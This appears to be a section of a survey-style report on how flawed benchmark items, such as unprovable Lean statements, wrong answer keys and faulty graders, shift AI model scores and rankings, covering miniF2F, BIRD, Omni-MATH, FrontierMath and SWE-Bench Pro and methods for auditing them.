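The paper's abstract gives the best accuracy on the old miniF2F as about 36% in one sentence and 40% in another, compared with 70% on v2. The results table supports the 70%, but its best strict scores on the old version are higher than the abstract's, at 49.2% on the test half and 54.9% on the validation half. The 40% matches DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's test score of 40.2%, so the abstract may have been written before the team added Goedel-V2-7B. If so, the improvement from 40% to 70% compares two different provers. With the Kimina autoformalizer, each prover scored between 17.6 and 23.4 points higher on the test half of v2 than on that of the old version.

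### Smaller re-scoring experiments

The 20 unprovable statements that Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected, which came from four datasets, are a more direct test of how much such items lower a prover's score. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B solved none of the original statements, but after the corrections they solved 3 and 2, respectively.

Twenty items are too few to measure a pass rate well. Solving 3 of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 36%, and solving 2 gives about 3% to 30%. If 4% of a benchmark's items were unprovable, repairing them would raise the first prover's score by between 0.2 and 1.4 points. The 20 items were also not a random sample of unprovable statements, since the checkers find only certain kinds.

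DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 5 (38%) of the 13 repaired statements in miniF2F's test half. The difference from 15% could easily be due to chance, or the miniF2F problems may be easier. Both experiments show that a prover can solve some unprovable items once they are repaired, but neither gives a rate that one could safely apply to another benchmark.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the opposite effect when they compared ProofNet with its corrected version, ProofNet#. Repairing the weakened statements lowered the pass rates of the provers they tested. They give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the drop is unclear. They conclude that the two effects can partly cancel, which makes a reported pass rate unreliable unless someone has checked the individual items.

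This comparison may also include changes to how a problem is stated that don't alter its meaning. One ProofNet exercise concerns perfect sets, which are closed sets with no isolated points. The original version spelled out a definition because Mathlib had none at the time. ProofNet# uses the definition that Mathlib has since added, which comes with many already proved theorems. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, but a prover working in Lean has to prove this before it can switch between them. A change like this could raise or lower a pass rate.

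Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ProofAug*, got a higher score after correcting problems in Isabelle, another proof assistant. They proved 61.9% of miniF2F's test problems in their original Isabelle form. The total rose to 66.0%, about 10 more problems, after they fixed typing errors and changed some variables from natural numbers to integers. But the limit was 2,100 model queries per problem for the second score, compared with about 1,400 for the first. They also ran the corrected version only on theorems they had not yet proved, so the total could not fall. The 4.1-point gain therefore includes the benefit of extra attempts and leaves out any loss from statements that became harder.

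### The ceiling that unprovable statements set

Even a perfect prover can't score above 1 − u. More attempts or a better model can raise a and b, but not this limit. If 2% of the items are unprovable, the highest possible score is 98%.

The limit hardly matters for a weak prover, but flawed items make up a growing share of a prover's failures as it improves. On this benchmark, unprovable items account for 5% of the failures at a score of 60%, 20% at 90%, 40% at 95% and all of them at 98%. Liu, Sun and colleagues gave this as their reason for correcting the Isabelle statements.

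The limit also makes progress near the top look smaller. If 5% of a benchmark is unprovable and the rest is sound, a prover that improves from 90% to 99% on the sound problems moves only from 85.5% to 94.1% on the whole benchmark. Most of the remaining 6% is unprovable, so it isn't room for improvement.

The miniF2F test half that Ospanov and colleagues audited has 13 unprovable statements among its 244, so the highest possible score is 231/244, or 94.7%. Yet *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, lists 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which solved 243 of the 244 problems, and 99.2% for Hilbert. Unless Lean accepted invalid proofs, these systems must have worked on a version with at least some of the false statements corrected. The survey copies each figure from its source without rerunning the provers, so the lower scores it lists may be for different versions of the statements. Part of the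 improvement in scores over time could therefore come from repairs to the benchmark. The Kimina-Prover developers, for example, had fixed five unprovable statements before Ospanov and colleagues began their audit.

PutnamBench, a set of 672 Lean problems from the Putnam university competition, is also nearly solved. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the best entry on the PutnamBench leaderboard in January 2026 was Aleph Prover, which solved 668 problems with a spending limit of $1,400. It had solved 637 with a limit of $400. In October, *Maestro* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI agents, reported machine-checked disproofs of 22 statements across several benchmarks, including two in PutnamBench.

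One of the two false statements concerns a power series f whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. The problem is to prove that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. The Lean version has `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1)/2. The series diverges at 1, and Lean assigns a divergent sum the value 0, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational. Writing `f (1/2)` fixes the error. If both false statements were already in the January version, no prover could have solved more than 670 problems, and two of Aleph Prover's four failures were due to benchmark errors that more spending could not have overcome.

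The maximum possible score can be much lower if nobody has filtered the statements. In *MechGeo*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 translate 200 geometry problems with their formalization system. Three experts then judged whether each translation was faithful, and a prover based on GPT-5.6-Sol tried to prove or refute it.

| Expert verdict | Proved | Refuted | Neither within the time limit |
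|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful (157) | 128 | 22 | 7 |
| Not faithful (43) | 17 | 23 | 3 |
| All (200) | 145 | 45 | 10 |

The prover scores 72.5% when only proofs are counted. But 45 of the statements are false, including 22 that the experts had approved, so the score could not have exceeded 77.5%. The prover proved 95% of the 135 statements that the experts approved and it did not refute. It also proved 17 of the 20 unfaithful statements that it did not refute, which accounts for 8.5 points of its score. The false statements lower the score much more than the proofs of unfaithful statements raise it, as the formula predicts for a strong prover.

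Geometry is especially prone to such errors because a diagram rules out degenerate cases that a Lean statement must exclude explicitly. Problem 2 of IMO 2007 involves a parallelogram ABCD. The translation did not require A, B and C to form a proper triangle, so the prover refuted it with a "parallelogram" whose corners all lie on one line.

Shen and colleagues investigated the cause of the score ceiling using the 43 IMO problems in the set. The prover had proved 29 of the translations and refuted the other 14. After experts repaired those 14, usually by adding a missing condition on the order or position of the points, the unchanged prover proved them all, and its score rose from 67% to 100%. On the 14 geometry problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, an existing benchmark, it proved 12 and refuted 2, then proved those 2 after repair.

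False statements lower a weaker model's score by fewer points. The prover solved 67 of the 200 statements when it used DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead of GPT-5.6-Sol. If each model could prove repaired versions of the 45 false statements as often as it proved the 155 that nobody had refuted, the false statements lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 10 percentage points and GPT-5.6-Sol's by about 21.

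## How flawed problems change comparisons between models

Many people use benchmarks more to compare models than to learn their exact scores. Flawed problems would not change the models' order if they raised or lowered every score equally. They can reverse the order of two models only if the one that is worse on sound problems does much better on the flawed ones.

### When the order reverses

Suppose that model A leads model B by g percentage points on the sound items and by h points on the flawed ones, and that a share q of the items is flawed. Over the whole benchmark,

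observed lead of A = (1 − q)g + qh.

If g is positive, B still comes out ahead when its lead on the flawed items, −h, is large enough:

−h > g(1 − q)/q.

Suppose that a tenth of a benchmark's items are flawed. Model A solves 80% of the sound items and 20% of the flawed ones, while model B solves 77% and 60%. Then A scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74.0%, B scores 0.9 × 77% + 0.1 × 60% = 75.3%, and B leads by 1.3 points. B overtakes A only if it leads by more than 27 points on the flawed items, and here it leads by 40. If both models had solved the same share of the flawed items, A would have led by 2.7 points overall, compared with 3 on the sound items alone.

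The table gives the largest lead that flawed items can cancel when model A outscores model B on sound items. The last column shows the extreme case, in which B solves every flawed item and A solves none.

| Flawed share | B leads by 20 points on flawed items | B leads by 40 points | B leads by 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
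| 25% | 6.7 | 13.3 | 33.3 |

Weakened and vacuous statements can reverse the order that models have on the sound items. So can wrong answer keys on final-answer benchmarks, since some models may match a wrong key more often than others. Unprovable statements can't reverse the order, because every prover scores zero on them and h is 0.

Both kinds of flaw can also hide a difference that would appear after repair. When Ospanov and colleagues repaired the unprovable statements in miniF2F's test half, Goedel-V2-7B gained three more problems than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Weakened statements hid a larger difference. Goedel-Prover-SFT and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B each proved 33 of the 45 excessively simplified statements, but after correction Goedel-Prover-SFT proved 13 and Kimina proved 24. Over the whole test half, Kimina's lead grew from 17 problems to 26.

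### Two provers on miniF2F

The clearest switch in ranking in formal mathematics is between DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B. In one experiment by Ospanov and colleagues, both provers worked from the Kimina autoformalizer's translations and received full credit for every accepted proof. DeepSeek led by 69.7% to 60.2% on the old test half and by 63.5% to 62.3% on v2s, the corrected version. On v2c, which also restores the competition wording, Kimina led narrowly, by 56.1% to 55.7%.

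The next table shows DeepSeek's lead in percentage points in each comparable experiment. The strict rule gives no credit for proofs of excessively simplified statements.

| Source of the Lean statements | Half | Old | v2s | v2c | Old, strict rule | v2s, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina autoformalizer | Test | 9.5 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Kimina autoformalizer | Validation | 10.6 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
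| Herald | Test | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Herald | Validation | 12.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| The benchmark itself | Test | 8.2 | 9.1 | 7.4 | | |
| The benchmark itself | Validation | 6.4 | 5.4 | 2.9 | | |

v2s mostly corrects errors in the old version, while v2c mostly adds difficulty to v2s, since the prover often has to find or choose the answer as well as prove it. In the first row, DeepSeek's lead fell by 24 problems, and the corrections account for 20 of those, but DeepSeek fell behind only on v2c. Because v2c partly tests a different skill, this reversal isn't a case of flawed problems hiding which prover was better.

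Translation failures also narrow the gap on v2c. Experts accepted the Kimina autoformalizer's translations for 91.0% of the v2s test problems but only 75.4% of the v2c problems. A problem without a usable translation presumably counts as a failure for both provers, so it affects their comparison the same way an unprovable statement does.

The strict columns help explain why correction narrowed the lead. On the old version, DeepSeek's lead is 4 to 6 points smaller under the strict rule than under full credit, for both translators and both halves. DeepSeek had evidently proved more oversimplified statements than Kimina. Under the strict rule, correction reduced DeepSeek's lead in only one of the four rows. So the old full-credit scores overstated DeepSeek's lead, but DeepSeek was probably still the better prover.

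The five provers that Ospanov and colleagues tested kept the same order on both halves of all three versions when they worked directly from the benchmark's own Lean statements. The formula shows why DeepSeek stayed ahead of Kimina. On the old test half, DeepSeek solved 9 more of the 85 weakened statements (10.6 points) and 11 more of the 146 statements outside the weakened and unprovable groups (7.5 points). Since DeepSeek led on both groups, no mixture of them could have put Kimina ahead.

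### How much is sampling error

With 244 problems, a lead of 1.2 points is three problems, and −0.4 is one. When two provers attempt the same problems, only the problems that exactly one of them solves affect the lead. If there are D of these and the lead is small, its standard error is about

√D / 244.

If D is 30, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% margin is about 4.4 points either way. A lead of three problems is within the margin even if D is 3, the lowest possible value, so the v2s and v2c results in the first row are both ties. The lead of 23 problems on the old version is outside the margin unless the provers disagreed on well over 100 problems.

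Chance also affects which model ranks first. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) repeatedly split benchmarks into random halves, ranked models on one half and checked their scores on the other. On the language part of LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, the top model scored an average of 3.2 points higher on the half used for ranking than on the other half. On a set of telecom customer-service tasks, the difference was only 0.2 points. A model that drops from first place after a correction may therefore have been there partly by luck.

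### Text-to-SQL benchmarks

Model rankings have changed more in text-to-SQL, where a system translates a question into SQL, a language for querying databases. This task resembles autoformalization, except that the benchmark supplies a reference query as its answer key. One question in BIRD, a widely used benchmark, asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. The benchmark can therefore score a system that makes the same mistake above one that answers the question as worded.

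Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of about 500 questions. They then drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected every error they found. They ran all 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard on the original and corrected versions. Some systems moved as many as nine places in the ranking. CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%.

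A score based on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 points, so some of this movement is probably chance. But the uncorrected sample reproduced the full development set's ranking fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean an identical order), while the correlation between the sample's rankings before and after correction was only 0.32. With only 16 systems, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.32 figure runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the uncorrected ranking may still contain some information about the corrected one.

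*SALUS* (2026), which describes an automated auditor for these benchmarks, notes that correcting one question can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/N, where N is the number of questions. The change reaches 2/N when one system loses credit for the question and the other gains it. For BIRD's development set, 2/N is 0.13 percentage points, so a few dozen corrections can matter if they mostly favour the same system. After allowing for the estimated error rate, *SALUS* could not separate the first-place system from any of the next 20 with 95% confidence.

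The official ranking uses a hidden test set, which may have the same problem. *SALUS* calculated that if the test set were clean and independent, its ranking would correlate with the development ranking at about 0.41 on Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement. The actual figure was 0.66, which suggests that the two sets share mistakes or conventions that some systems have learned to reproduce. The calculation of the gaps assumes that corrections affect each system independently, which may not hold if many systems use the same underlying model.

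### Changing the grader

Faulty grading can change the ranking of models even if every question and answer key is correct. *Omni-MATH* is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems with final answers, graded by the model Omni-Judge. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the problems and set aside those unsuitable for final-answer grading, which left 4,181. They then had Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini grade the same answers from five models.

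| Model | Omni-Judge | Place | GPT-5 mini | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 1 | 86.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 2 | 84.5% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 3 | 89.9% | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 4 | 83.0% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 5 | 79.3% | 5 |

Kimi went from leading Gemini by 3.6 points to trailing it by 3.1. The 95% margin of error on each score is about one point, so sampling error can't explain the reversal. In one case, Omni-Judge rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the answer key had 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

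Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. They found that the benchmark was at fault in some cases, and that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest. GPT-5's score rose by only one point when GPT-5 mini was the grader. The totals imply that GPT-5 mini accepted roughly 190 answers that Omni-Judge had rejected and rejected roughly 150 that it had accepted. These changes mostly cancelled out for GPT-5, but not for Gemini, whose score rose by 6.5 points. The mathematicians sampled only GPT-5's answers, so they did not directly confirm that this increase was correct, though Omni-Judge's poor record makes it likely.

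Grading problems also seem to explain a well-known change in DeepSeek-R1's ranking on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) reports that the model ranked third from the bottom before a revision of the benchmark and second after it. According to a Stanford AI Lab post about the same work, a manual check of the first 100 questions found that about 30 were invalid. Of those, 93.3% had grading problems, such as a grader that accepted "4" but not "$4.00". A strong model that regularly writes its answers in an unexpected format could lose many points this way, which would explain DeepSeek-R1's low initial rank.

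DeepSeek-R1's high rank after revision is plausible. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, removing 26 and correcting the answer to one. DeepSeek-R1 made one error on the remaining 274, which tied it for the fewest among 24 models. But 11 of the 24 models made between one and three errors. With scores this close, one or two questions can move a model many places, so a large change in rank can come from a small change in score.

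Formal benchmarks mostly avoid such grading errors, except where a script also compares an answer with a key, as on CombiBench.

### Removing flagged tasks from coding leaderboards

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an auditing agent on Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major issue in 25.7% of all tasks and 13.2% of the mathematics tasks. For example, one coding task requires an AI agent to set up a virtual machine that accepts keyboard input from a program, but the test checks for the connection only at one file path, which the instructions never mention.

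Wang and colleagues then removed flagged tasks from two leaderboards for coding agents and recalculated the scores. The auditor had also read records of the agents' attempts on these leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the top three systems kept their ranks, but others moved by up to eight places. Whether a system rose or fell often depended on which tasks the researchers removed.

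| System on SWE-bench Verified | Original place | Place without tasks that had major or minor issues | Place without tasks that had major issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| ACoder | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Warp | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Sonar with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15 | 7 | 14 |

Warp rose seven places under the broad filter and fell four under the narrow one. After the broad filter, places 4 to 15 span only 0.8 points. The steps between the scores imply that about 390 tasks remained, so three tasks separate fourth place from fifteenth. These changes in rank are weak evidence about which system is better. The third-place system was two points ahead of the fourth, which helps explain why the top three did not change.

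The changes on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, are harder to dismiss. Two of its entries use the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with different agent software. On the original tasks, ForgeCode scored 81.8% and Terminus-KIRA 74.7%. Removing only the tasks with major issues reduced ForgeCode's lead to 1.7 points. Without the tasks that had major or minor issues, ForgeCode scored 88.2% and Terminus-KIRA 88.4%. If a quarter of the tasks were flagged for major or minor issues, ForgeCode must have led by about 29 points on those and been slightly behind on the rest. It may have been better at guessing unstated requirements, or its developers may have tuned it on similar tasks. We can't tell which from the scores.

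The narrow filter is probably the fairer test. Wang and colleagues define a minor issue as one that a solver with enough expertise can resolve, so excluding tasks with minor issues may remove some that are merely hard. Reviewers fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings sampled from SWE-bench Verified. In a separate sample from 12 benchmarks, where the auditor had seen no attempts, they fully confirmed 73% of the major findings and 63% of the minor ones.

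Removing items is also a weaker test than repairing them, because the remaining items may differ from the removed ones in topic and difficulty. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) makes this point and recommends repairing the items and rerunning every model on them. Jin and Zhu did this, as did Ospanov and colleagues.

### Why the order often holds

*BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks before and after removing flagged questions. Removing questions that appear online, or that a model can answer from the options alone, left the ranking unchanged. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of questions at random. The random removal is a useful baseline because removing any questions can reorder models with similar scores.

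Model rankings also changed little in a small check in *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators. When human reviewers corrected an automated judge's errors on 50 images from five models, first place stayed the same, and the reported correlation implies that only one pair of models changed order. On Humanity's Last Exam, the corrections by Zhai and colleagues raised scores by an average of 7 to 10 points across eight models. If every model's gain was in that range, the corrections could not have reversed a lead of more than 3 points. Rankings on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, were also stable after its correction.

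The formula explains much of the contrast. A wrong key that no model matches, or a false statement that no prover can prove, lowers every model's score by the same amount, so the models stay in the order they have on the sound items even if all the scores are much too low. The order can change when success on a flawed item depends on a habit that only some models have, such as writing answers in a certain format or following a benchmark's mistaken conventions. The share of flawed items also matters. In BIRD it may be above half, and at that level even a large lead on the sound items does little to protect a model's rank.

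The risk is smaller for provers that work from fixed Lean statements, because a stronger prover usually also proves more of the weakened statements. The risk grows if one prover has trained on a flawed version of the benchmark or is unusually good at finding contradictions among assumptions. It is also greater among the best provers, whose scores may differ by only a few problems.

### Comparing scores from different forks

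Two papers that appear to report scores on the same benchmark sometimes use different versions of it. These versions, or *forks*, arise when teams translate the files to a new release of Lean or correct some of the statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used forks of miniF2F: the original release, one from the Draft, Sketch, and Prove project, Yang's Lean 4 port, and versions from the Kimina-Prover developers and Harmonic. They add that researchers often don't report which fork they used.

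The forks differ in size as well as wording. Yang's port has 488 problems, Harmonic's has 485, and the Kimina-Prover version has only the 244 test problems. Some also divide the problems differently between the test and validation halves. The number of false statements varies too. The static checkers certified five counterexamples in an early copy of Yang's port and none in a later one, so even naming the port doesn't fully identify the statements used.

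Suppose that one paper reports prover A's score on fork 1, written A₁, and another reports prover B's score on fork 2, written B₂. The apparent lead of A is

A₁ − B₂ = (A₁ − B₁) + (B₁ − B₂).

The first bracket is A's lead on the same fork, and the second is how much easier fork 1 is for B. For Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B on the old test half and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on v2c, this gives

65.2 − 64.4 = (65.2 − 73.4) + (73.4 − 64.4) = −8.2 + 9.0 = 0.8.

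Kimina appears to lead DeepSeek by 0.8 points when the two provers work from different Lean statements, but it trails by more than 7 points on either version when both work from the same ones. The numbers in both papers would be correct. A difference between forks affects all of one prover's results and none of the other's, so it can reverse a ranking that flawed problems within a single fork would not change.

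The version of Lean can also affect scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug in versions before 4.20 that let at least three invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 pass, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. On miniF2F's test half, one problem counts for 0.4 points, which equals the gap between DeepSeek and Kimina on v2c with Kimina's translations.

Running both provers on the same files, with the same version of Lean and the same number of attempts, avoids these difficulties. If that isn't possible, a reader can still compare the provers on the problems whose Lean statements are identical in the two forks, provided both teams have published results for each problem and not just an overall percentage.

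## Auditing and repairing a benchmark already in use

Once a benchmark is in use, auditors have the results of many models on every item, which its builders lacked. They can use these results to decide which items to read first, which helps because few teams have the resources to reread thousands of problems.

### Reading the items that models fail

Models fail most flawed items, so their failures are an obvious place to start an audit. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve language models on medical multiple-choice questions, tests this approach. Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 questions from three groups. The researchers shuffled the groups and hid the models' answers, so Opus could not tell which questions the models had failed. It chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined all 136 flags and upheld 125.

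| Group | Questions | Flags that stood | Wrong or outdated key | Another answer equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 (61%) | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor with little time would do best to start with the questions that every model missed. The 60 solved questions act as a control group. Opus flagged none of them, so it would probably flag fewer than 5% of similar questions. But these questions are easy, and on a hard one Opus may make the same mistake as the other models and conclude that the answer key is wrong. Some of the 65 flags in the first row could therefore be false alarms.

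Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order of the models stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models that had been tied moved 0.3 points apart.

### Agreement against the answer key

A model's failure alone doesn't show whether a question is hard or its answer key is wrong. The key is more suspect when many models give the same "wrong" answer. If twelve models each picked at random among three wrong options, they would all pick the same one about once in 177,000 cases.

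In a December 2026 preprint, Liang Yue and Eric Vance applied this idea to MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions. On 69 of these, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the other 6 remain unresolved.

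One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when the country imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The answer key lists both as falling. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as the import subtracts from net exports.

This signal is precise but misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had already corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and the twelve models unanimously contradicted the original key in only 34 of those cases. An auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

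The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If the searches were independent and covered the same questions, the total number of wrong keys would be about

(found by experts × found by unanimity) / found by both = 85 × 63 / 34 ≈ 158.

The two searches together found 114 wrong keys, so about 44 would remain. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to catch the most obvious errors, so their results overlap more than they would if the searches were independent.

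Agreement short of unanimity is much weaker evidence. In the medical audit, all twelve models disagreed with the key on 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same alternative answer. Flags were upheld for 59 of the 94, or 63%, hardly more than the 61% for all 107. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes such shared errors to common blind spots, which also limit voting among language-model judges.

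For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't simply replace the key with the models' answer. Even in the 63 resolved MMLU cases, the models' shared answer was wrong twice. One question had no fully correct option, and for another the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models gave.

Benchmarks that ask only for proofs have no final answers to compare, so the closest equivalent to models agreeing on an alternative answer is a proof of the statement's negation. A single prover is enough, because Lean's kernel checks the proof.

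### Looking for odd response patterns

Truong and colleagues use more of the information in the results. Their method looks for questions that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones. It works as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and enter 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Assume that a model's total score captures everything the benchmark measures about its ability. Under standard conditions, this implies the *Rasch model*, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty z correctly with probability 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ)).
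3. Under this model, a more able system has a better chance on every question. Results on any two questions should therefore have a correlation of at least zero.
4. For each question, calculate three statistics that should not be negative. One is the average correlation with every other question, using a version of correlation designed for yes-or-no results. Another compares the question's links to the rest of the benchmark with what chance would produce. The last is the correlation between the question and the total score.
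5. Rank the questions from most to least anomalous, and have experts read them in that order.

An invented example shows what the last statistic can and can't detect. Six models have total scores of 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40.

| Item | Results, from strongest to weakest model | Correlation with total score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and fairly hard | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.88 |
| Wrong key that matches a common mistake | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.88 |
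| Weakened statement | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.65 |
| Unprovable statement | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Undefined |

The wrong answer key stands out, but the weakened statement looks like an ordinary easy item because stronger provers do better on it too. The unprovable statement has no correlation with anything because every prover gets the same result. The method is therefore much better suited to finding wrong keys and faulty grading than the flaws typical of formal benchmarks.

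Truong and colleagues tested the method on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of them as invalid. All three statistics found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of disagreement among models, but the gains fell off quickly as reviewers went down the list, and no single statistic found every invalid question. In the best result across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed 84% of the flagged questions as flawed. Truong and colleagues also had a language model review the flagged questions and write short justifications, which gave the experts less to check.

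Sound problems can also have negative correlations. If a benchmark is mostly algebra, a prover that specialises in geometry may have a low total score but solve the few geometry problems that the others miss, which would make those problems look flawed. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can be negative when questions draw on different skills.

### What an audit of failures misses

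An auditor who reads only a model's failures will miss the flawed problems it solves, which can be the majority of the flawed problems on a formal benchmark. On the old test half of miniF2F, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B failed 65 of the 244 problems. Those failures included all 13 unprovable statements but only 12 of the 85 weakened ones. Reading every failure would have exposed at most 25 of the 98 flawed statements in these two groups, because the prover solved the other 73.

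Acting on such an audit can make the score less accurate. Removing those 25 statements would have raised the prover's score from 73.4% to 81.7% (179/219). When Ospanov and colleagues corrected statements whether or not provers had solved them, the same prover's score fell to 68%.

The clean control group in the medical audit therefore provides little reassurance about formal mathematics benchmarks. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question has to match the key, which is some evidence that the key is right, but a proof of a Lean statement is no evidence that the statement matches its source. An auditor of a formal benchmark should also review a random sample of solved items and read the proofs, starting with the unexpectedly short ones.

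### The correction of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a set of difficult, mostly private mathematics problems. A program compares a model's final answer with the answer key. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate material, and Tier 4 is at research level. A specialist can take several days to solve one of the harder problems, so checking the answer keys is slow.

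On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but waited for a full human review before publishing new scores. Version 2 followed on June 12, and the number of changes is in the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
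|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The final count is about 30 problems higher than the May notice implied, so later work must have found more errors as well as ruling out false alarms. Epoch removed few of the faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but 7 of the 19 in Tier 4.

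Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary on the update, lists lost signs, answers off by one, and correct solutions copied wrongly into the checking code. Mistakes like these leave the mathematical idea intact, which helps explain why Epoch could correct and keep 135 problems.

All scores rose, and the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led version 2 with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. One would expect a stable ranking if most of the wrong keys matched no model's answer. The stable ranking is also mildly reassuring about the review, because GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors and could have biased the key towards its own mistakes.

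The correction accounts for only part of the progress on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that when GPT-5.2 Pro set a record in January 2026, all models together had ever solved 17 of the 48 private problems, or 35%. The commentary puts GPT-5.5 alone at about 72.5% on the corrected set. The correction alone could hardly raise a model's score from 35% to 73%. Suppose a model had solved 17 of the old problems, all of them sound. Removing 7 faulty problems leaves 41, and solving all 12 corrected ones would bring the model to 29 of 41, or 71%. To get even that far, it would have to solve every corrected problem while still failing 12 of the 29 that had been sound all along. A larger rise would also require new solutions to unchanged problems.

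### OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks have a similar history. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and concluded that it no longer gave a meaningful signal because its design was flawed and models had seen benchmark material in training (contamination). OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited that too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit, which covered SWE-Bench Pro. In each task, a model must change a software project, and hidden tests check whether the change works. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and studied the project's code several times, and a researcher made the final judgement.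 In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed their own views before seeing the filter's analysis.

The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all tasks are broken. Nobody describes a comparable review of the 445 unflagged tasks, so the true share could be higher. If 5% of those were also broken, the total would rise by 22 tasks, or 3 percentage points.

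The faults fall into four groups. Some tests are too strict and require details that the instructions never mention. Some instructions leave out requirements that a model could not reasonably infer. Other instructions are misleading. In one task, for example, they show one leading space in the expected output, but the hidden test requires two. Some tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

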